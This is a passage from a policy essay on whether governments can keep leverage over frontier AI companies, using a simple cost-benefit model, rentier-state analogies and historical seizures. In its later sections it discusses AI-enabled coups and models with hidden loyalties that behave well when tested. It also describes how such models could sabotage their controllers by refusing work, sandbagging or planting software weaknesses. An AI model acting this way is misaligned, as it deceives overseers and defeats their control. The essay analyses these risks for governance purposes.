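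These figures suggest that the country would lose little if officials withdrew one company's models, and more if investors concluded that the whole AI boom was over. The armed forces need the models more urgently, but the Pentagon has four on its classified networks and could replace any one of them within months.

Cyber defence may become the strongest form of dependence. A bank can manage for a while without a model that writes its reports, but it can't go long without one that finds security flaws in its software if attackers have a similar model. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that after the summer's break-ins, the White House worked with technology companies on unpublished safety measures, while the companies suggested ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts.

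### Why the state's need may grow

Barnett expects restricting AI to become politically harder as armies, businesses and ordinary people build it into their work. Investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption of continued progress will oppose a halt, and companies may use their own models to persuade the public to oppose it too. To reduce the losses from a halt, Barnett proposes that governments restrict the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones that aren't dangerous. A halt would then mean giving up the benefits of the next model, but not every model already in use.

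*The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. Barnett considers companies' political influence reversible, society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If that is right, a government that has become too reliant on AI firms may still recover its leverage by finding substitutes, but probably not if it has lost the technical means of control.

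*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does most of this work, governments will depend on AI and the profits it generates rather than on their people. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources and can ignore their citizens.

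Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the same comparison with oil states in their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that a government pays for schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Once AI produces most economic value, that reason disappears, and workers can no longer bargain by withholding their labour. Norway escaped the usual fate of oil states because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, but Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could do as well.

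Their argument affects both the cost and the gain a government weighs when deciding whether to enforce a rule. Punishing an AI company that supplied much of the budget would cost the state a great deal, so S would be high. R, the state's gain from acting, would fall because officials who no longer needed their citizens would gain less by protecting them. The United States is far from this position. In 2024, personal income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income tax supplied about a tenth.

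The comparison with oil is also weaker as a prediction about firms, because states that depended on oil revenue often took control of the companies that pumped it. Saudi Arabia, for instance, completed its purchase of Aramco from American owners in 1980. Heavy dependence on a company's revenue can make a government want to own the company. Under state ownership, citizens might be no better off, but the government would still control the firm.

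Another objection, from a reader on LessWrong, is that the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* is implausible because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous, with a handful of owners holding roughly equal systems. That is a fair criticism of the essays as a forecast of a stable future, but the danger remains during a transition, when AI companies might pay a large share of taxes for some years.

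Fear of other countries can raise S even where a government barely uses AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China have cited the race between them to argue against safety rules. Abiri argues that leads don't last, because the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On that evidence, a government that delayed one model would give up only a short advantage, and S is lower than officials believe. This argument would fail if AI began to speed up its own development enough to turn a short lead into a long one.

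### Two ways for leverage to end

In the example that introduced the model, c was 2, F was 10, S was 1 and R was 3. Leverage ends if S rises to 3 or more, because the firm then no longer expects the state to act. It also ends if F falls to 2 or below, because the firm then has no reason to obey even if it is certain that the state will act. If the firm puts the chance of the state acting (q) at only 0.8, it loses its reason to obey sooner, when F falls to 2.5.

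The invented figures below show how the speed of progress could determine which comes first. With slow progress, S rises by 0.5 a year as hospitals and ministries adopt AI, while F falls by 0.5 a year as the firm builds its own power supply and finds customers elsewhere. With fast progress, the firm keeps its best model to itself and uses it to prevent 80% of the harm the state tries to do.

| | Today | Slow progress, after four years | Fast progress, after one year |
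|---|---|---|---|
| State's loss (S) | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| State's gain (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Firm's loss (F) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Firm's cost of obeying (c) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does the state gain by acting? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would the firm obey if it were sure the state would act? | Yes | Yes | No |

If progress is slow, the state's growing need for the company is likely to end its leverage before the company's shrinking need for the state does. Customers can adopt a new model in months or years, while a company would need decades to replace the grid, TSMC and the courts. In the example, F would take sixteen years to fall to 2. The government could keep its leverage longer by keeping several suppliers, which would lower S.

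If progress is fast, a company could become less vulnerable to the government before the government comes to depend on it, because a powerful model might exist before many people outside the company rely on it. Neither other suppliers nor greater determination would help the government then. But a fast-moving company might also sell its model to the government at once. If officials needed the model to defend against other AI, the government's dependence could jump within months, before the company had become any less vulnerable.

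R may rise too, because the gain from stopping a model grows with the harm it could do. This is the main reason to expect leverage to last longer than the table suggests. If a model might disable the power grid, R could be 50, and the state would act even if it lost 20 by giving up the model. However, officials would have to recognise the danger in time, and the most harmful models may also be the ones they most want for themselves.

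Evidence on how fast AI will improve is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony from an industry body, notes that researchers in early 2025 predicted a score of 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026. Most leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos reached 93%. But the AI Security Institute was surprised by how quickly models broke into Zero Energy. Even when test scores rise steadily, what a model can do in practice can change suddenly once it is good enough to finish a whole attack.

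### One company far ahead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if AI speeds up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, and customers can replace one company's model with another's. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, three months would bring as much progress as thirty months do today.

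The leader's AI might then be too strong for anyone else's AI to resist. Police and armed forces would need the company's own product for protection against that AI. Cotra describes this as having to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be employing that executive's agents throughout its departments.

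A company might also refuse to sell its best model to anyone. Cotra thinks a developer with exclusive use of a vast number of superhuman AI workers could plausibly invent weapons that threatened the American military. The state would lose no service by shutting the company down, since it had never received one, but the company could resist.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into a model that others then use. A small group could keep for itself the AI that is best at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

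A president or general could exploit these dangers, just as a company could. A chief executive might have the most direct access to a model's training, but a head of state already commands armed forces that could adopt AI. Unlike the East India Company's army, an army of machines trained to obey one person would have no officers who could refuse orders.

Cotra suggests that governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies did both. A duty to sell would keep a company from having its best AI to itself, but it could put a dangerous model on the market before its safeguards were ready. Limiting sales to vetted buyers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, would reduce that danger.

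Current American policy partly works against the first proposal. A review that delays a model's release by 30 days extends the time in which only the developer, the government and a few others can use it. The unpublished framework reportedly limits access by the developer's employees during the review, which reduces the problem if the developer complies.

A requirement to train models to obey the law is harder to enforce than a duty to sell, because inspectors would need to detect loyalties that the developer had tried to hide. The law can also be unclear or unjust. Even so, a model that refused to help either its maker or a president break the law would protect the state without giving one official complete control.

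### Rival suppliers and state-built AI

Competition between AI companies is one reason to think Cotra's fear is exaggerated. As long as three or four companies have similar models, none can force concessions from a government by threatening to withhold its own. The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours, though it couldn't install it immediately. But competition protects governments less if one company gets far ahead.

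Abiri's evidence that leads fade quickly also comes from years in which developers published research and sold access to their best models, so competitors could learn from both. A company that kept its model internal would give competitors much less to copy, and they couldn't distill a model they had no access to. A government that helps the leading company stop theft and distillation may therefore end up with fewer alternative suppliers. The US government has good reasons to keep a dangerous model from China, but it could require the company to share some of its methods with a second trusted American supplier.

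A government could also build its own models. The United States has national laboratories with large computers and experience of secret work, and it built the atomic bomb in about three years. But it would have to compete for researchers when most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 and a few AI researchers have received offers worth hundreds of millions. It would also need chips that AI companies have already ordered. A public project that was years behind would be a useful backup for administration and ordinary cyber defence, but would offer little protection against a company with far better AI.

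The slow growth of physical industry gives the state a firmer advantage. A company with a highly capable model but no factories still needs other people's chips, power stations and workers. Even with perfect designs, it would need months or years to build an army, and a government could watch the deliveries. This advantage is weaker against attacks that need little equipment. Hacking takes only computers, and making a pathogen takes a laboratory but no heavy industry. A company could also get people to build things for it, by paying or deceiving them, long before it had enough robots.

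### Whether a government could seize a company's AI

A state that can't persuade a company might take it over. Data centres can't move, and soldiers could occupy one in a morning. Seizure would also stop most of the company's work, because a few hidden servers could not replace a gigawatt of computing.

American law allows the government to take over an AI company only if Congress authorizes it and the owners are paid. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Buying Anthropic at its early December value would cost about $2.2 trillion, nearly a third of a year's federal spending. Temporary control would be cheaper. When the government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, it paid the owners rent and left most of the managers in place.

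A company that saw a seizure coming could also thwart it. Its engineers could encrypt the weights or copy a terabyte of data to another country, and a very capable model might detect the government's preparations before the engineers did. Officials would therefore have to act quickly and secretly, which is difficult if they first need Congress to pass a law.

After a seizure, the government would need people who understood the system. Iran struggled to replace such experts when British technicians left after it nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951. Production fell by more than 90% by 1952, though mostly because Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Saudi Arabia bought Aramco gradually and kept many of its American staff, and oil production continued.

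An AI company's staff could cause similar trouble by resigning. The government can't lawfully force them to work, and rival companies would be eager to hire them. The effect of their absence would depend on what officials wanted to do with the system. Officials would need hardly anyone to switch it off. With the weights and supporting software, a small group of engineers from other companies could probably keep the existing model running. Building a better model would be much harder without the people who trained the existing one.

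This need for staff may shrink as AI takes over more of the research. If the model could maintain and improve itself, a government that controlled it could manage without most of the company's employees. The same change would make seizure useless if the model still obeyed the company, because it could refuse to work, deliberately do poor work, or leave weaknesses in military software for the company to exploit.

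Officials who held the weights of a model with a hidden loyalty could try to retrain it, but they might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded, since the model could behave well whenever it expected a test. They could instead delete it and use an older one, which would remove the danger but lose the abilities they wanted. If they needed those abilities to defend the country, they would still depend on the people who had trained the model, even after a successful raid. Inspectors would have a better chance of preventing this if they could examine the training from the start, when the government could still manage without the model.
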